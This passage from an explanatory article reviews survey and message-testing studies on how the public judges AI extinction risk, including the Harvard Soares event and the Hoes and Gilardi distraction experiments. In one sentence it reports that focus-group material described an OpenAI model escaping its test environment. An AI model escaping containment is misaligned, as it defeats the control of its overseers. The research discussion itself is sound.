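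One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. It was presented, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI could contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, and two of the real arguments did less than the decoy to raise their probability estimates. People can therefore rate an argument compelling without having followed it.

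The counterarguments seem to have persuaded people more than the arguments did. In a small early round, each argument had objections printed underneath, and 21 people lowered their estimate of the risk while seven raised it. When AI Impacts removed the objections, estimates rose overall. AI Impacts calls the exercise "small and scrappy", but the result may still be relevant to news coverage, since many stories about AI also present a warning with a sceptic's reply.

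The least effective argument was the one from expert opinion, which campaigners often use. The argument was that experts give extinction a substantial chance, for example 5%. One reader suggested that people moved their answers towards this number. That would often have meant lowering them, since half of all participants had started at 11% or more.

Appeals to experts can work when the message is favourable and contains no number to compare. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific consensus increased support for socially beneficial uses of AI. In another experiment, on 1,200 Americans, fearful messages about AI catastrophe raised people's sense of risk the most, but hopeful messages increased support for regulation the most, partly by convincing people that regulation could work.

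Few researchers have checked how long such effects last. An exception is King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public*, on workers managed by an algorithm. Good or bad experiences of working for the algorithm didn't change their views on using AI in policing, welfare or education. Reading expert commentary did, and the change was still there days later. Even initially sceptical workers grew more supportive after reading about benefits such as accuracy and consistency. But a few days is a short time, and opinions about government use of AI may be easier to change than opinions about extinction.

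### An evening at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote on superintelligence. He talked for about 13 minutes, spent 35 more answering questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin, and then took questions from the audience. Before and after, audience members chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The question was conditional on AI companies proceeding "largely unimpeded by external intervention".

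In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares report that the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9% among the 89 people they could match across both surveys. Of the 89, 29 moved up, six moved down and 54 stayed the same. The middle ranges were 20 points wide, so the rise is about the same as if one person in three had moved up one range and the rest had not moved.

The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject moved most, rising by 12 points on average, while the 32 who had heard a great deal rose by three. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none moved up and two moved down. Similarly, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists and superforecasters barely changed one another's views in four months of discussion. People who already have a considered view seem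 hard to persuade in either direction.

The Harvard study had no control group, such as a similar audience that spent the hour on something else. The rise could have come from Soares's arguments, from spending an hour thinking about a grim subject, or from a feeling that higher answers were expected, even though the survey was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey. If most of them were unimpressed, the figures overstate the effect. The second survey came straight after the event, so it can't show whether the change lasted.

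The starting figure isn't a reliable measure of public opinion either. People who attend an evening talk with that title are likely to be worried already, and the results include only about half of the roughly 180 who came. AI researchers gave a mean of 16.2% for nearly the same question, without the assumption about companies.

### Whether warnings distract from present harms

Critics of extinction warnings often say the warnings distract from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, about existential risk, present harms or AI's benefits. A control group read none. To keep the writing consistent,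 Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times.

The table shows how much higher or lower the answers of people who read about existential risk were than those of the control group. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests, some results will look significant by chance. An asterisk marks the results that remained significant after the researchers adjusted for this.

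| Question | Feb 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000 people) | June 2024 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can or will AI cause existential harm? (1–5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| Can or will AI cause present harms? (1–5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| How likely are present harms within ten years? (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How big would the impact of present harms be? (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

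The warnings raised people's ratings only slightly, since a rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one person in four moving up one step on a five-point scale. When the third experiment asked the same question on a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31, which is a smaller share of the scale and was no longer significant after the adjustment. Hoes and Gilardi realised after the first experiment that respondents might be confusing how likely a harm is with how big its impact would be, so they later asked about the two separately. The question also asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm, so readers may have come to think that AI could cause a catastrophe without expecting that it will.

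The only sign of distraction is the −0.42, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment and did not reappear in the larger third experiment. That experiment makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely, so if reading such headlines distracts people at all, the effect is probably slight.

In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. But when asked to suppose that the harms happened, they rated the impact of the two about equally. This is strange if respondents took the existential outcomes literally, because society can correct a biased hiring system but not an existential catastrophe. A ten-point scale may not let people show that they consider one outcome thousands of times worse than another. Ratings like these are a poor way to measure how much weight people give to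 irreversible harm.

Hoes and Gilardi report no follow-up, and reading five headlines once is very different from reading years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that their result is evidence against distraction in individuals, but points out that it doesn't show what happens to research funding and regulators' attention. A ministry has a limited budget, so it can't fund work on two problems as easily as a person can worry about both.

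### Which warnings make people act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans. Each participant saw 15 random sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling message in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last.

Trippenbach and colleagues are worried about extinction, so they had no reason to bias the test against it. But with only three messages per theme, one bad message can drag down a theme's average, as a line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality did for mental health. The test also measures which messages people prefer, not whether they change minds, and a message can come last of six and still persuade. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute extinction's poor result to people's reluctance to think about death and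 their poor grasp of exponential growth. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test either.

Extinction also came last in a British trial, though environmental harms came first there instead of jobs. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder, describes an experiment from March 2026 in which Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The top score is exactly 100, so the index is probably relative and 14 probably doesn't mean that 14% were willing to act. More than a quarter of all participants then signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, which may explain why people respond more to a nearby data centre than to a superintelligence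 that doesn't exist yet.

Social Change Lab's funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, included a matching experiment in the United States, but the post's author knew of no representative American trial of this kind. The closest recent American work is less rigorous. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs, then describing an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, and ending with future catastrophes. Conservative and liberal focus groups both responded well to this sequence. Without random assignment, the tests can't show whether the order matters or whether the news about the escaped model would have worked on its own.

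None of these experiments tested the effect of comparing AI to Pandora's box. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to two groups, warning both that the effects of AI are unknown and that nobody could reverse them, and mentioning the box to only one group. They could then ask separately whether AI is unpredictable and whether its harm would be permanent, since the comparison might well make people more certain of the first without persuading them of the second.

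### What survives a change of wording

Arguments barely change people's answers about AI risk, but the format of a question can change them enormously. This is probably because most people have an attitude to AI but no probability in mind until they have to give one in a survey. If so, they may hold quite firm attitudes while giving unstable estimates. A public median of 2% for extinction caused by AI would then be evidence that people don't dismiss the idea, but not that they would turn down a 1% risk and accept a 3% one.

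Rankings of AI risks are more stable. People put present harms ahead of existential ones whichever headlines they had just read, and researchers did much the same in the AI Impacts and UCL surveys. Extinction ranked last as a call to action in two countries and with two methods. But rankings can also change with the news. Anger about children's safety surged in the British trial's open comments during the peak week of a scandal over sexualised images made by the chatbot Grok.

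Trends and comparisons between groups can also be reliable if everyone answers the same question in the same format, because any distortion then affects all the answers. Trends pieced together from different questions are much less reliable. The founder's post, citing the Seismic Foundation, says that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, but Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for that foundation, describe the same concern as steady at around 60%.

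Comparing very small probabilities takes more care, even when the format is the same. Superforecasters used to writing 0.38% may be less affected by the percentage scale than experts who think in whole numbers, so the format could explain part of the gap between the two groups in the 2022 tournament. The researchers' 5% estimate was stable across several wordings and the first three waves of the AI Impacts survey, but all of those questions asked for a percentage.
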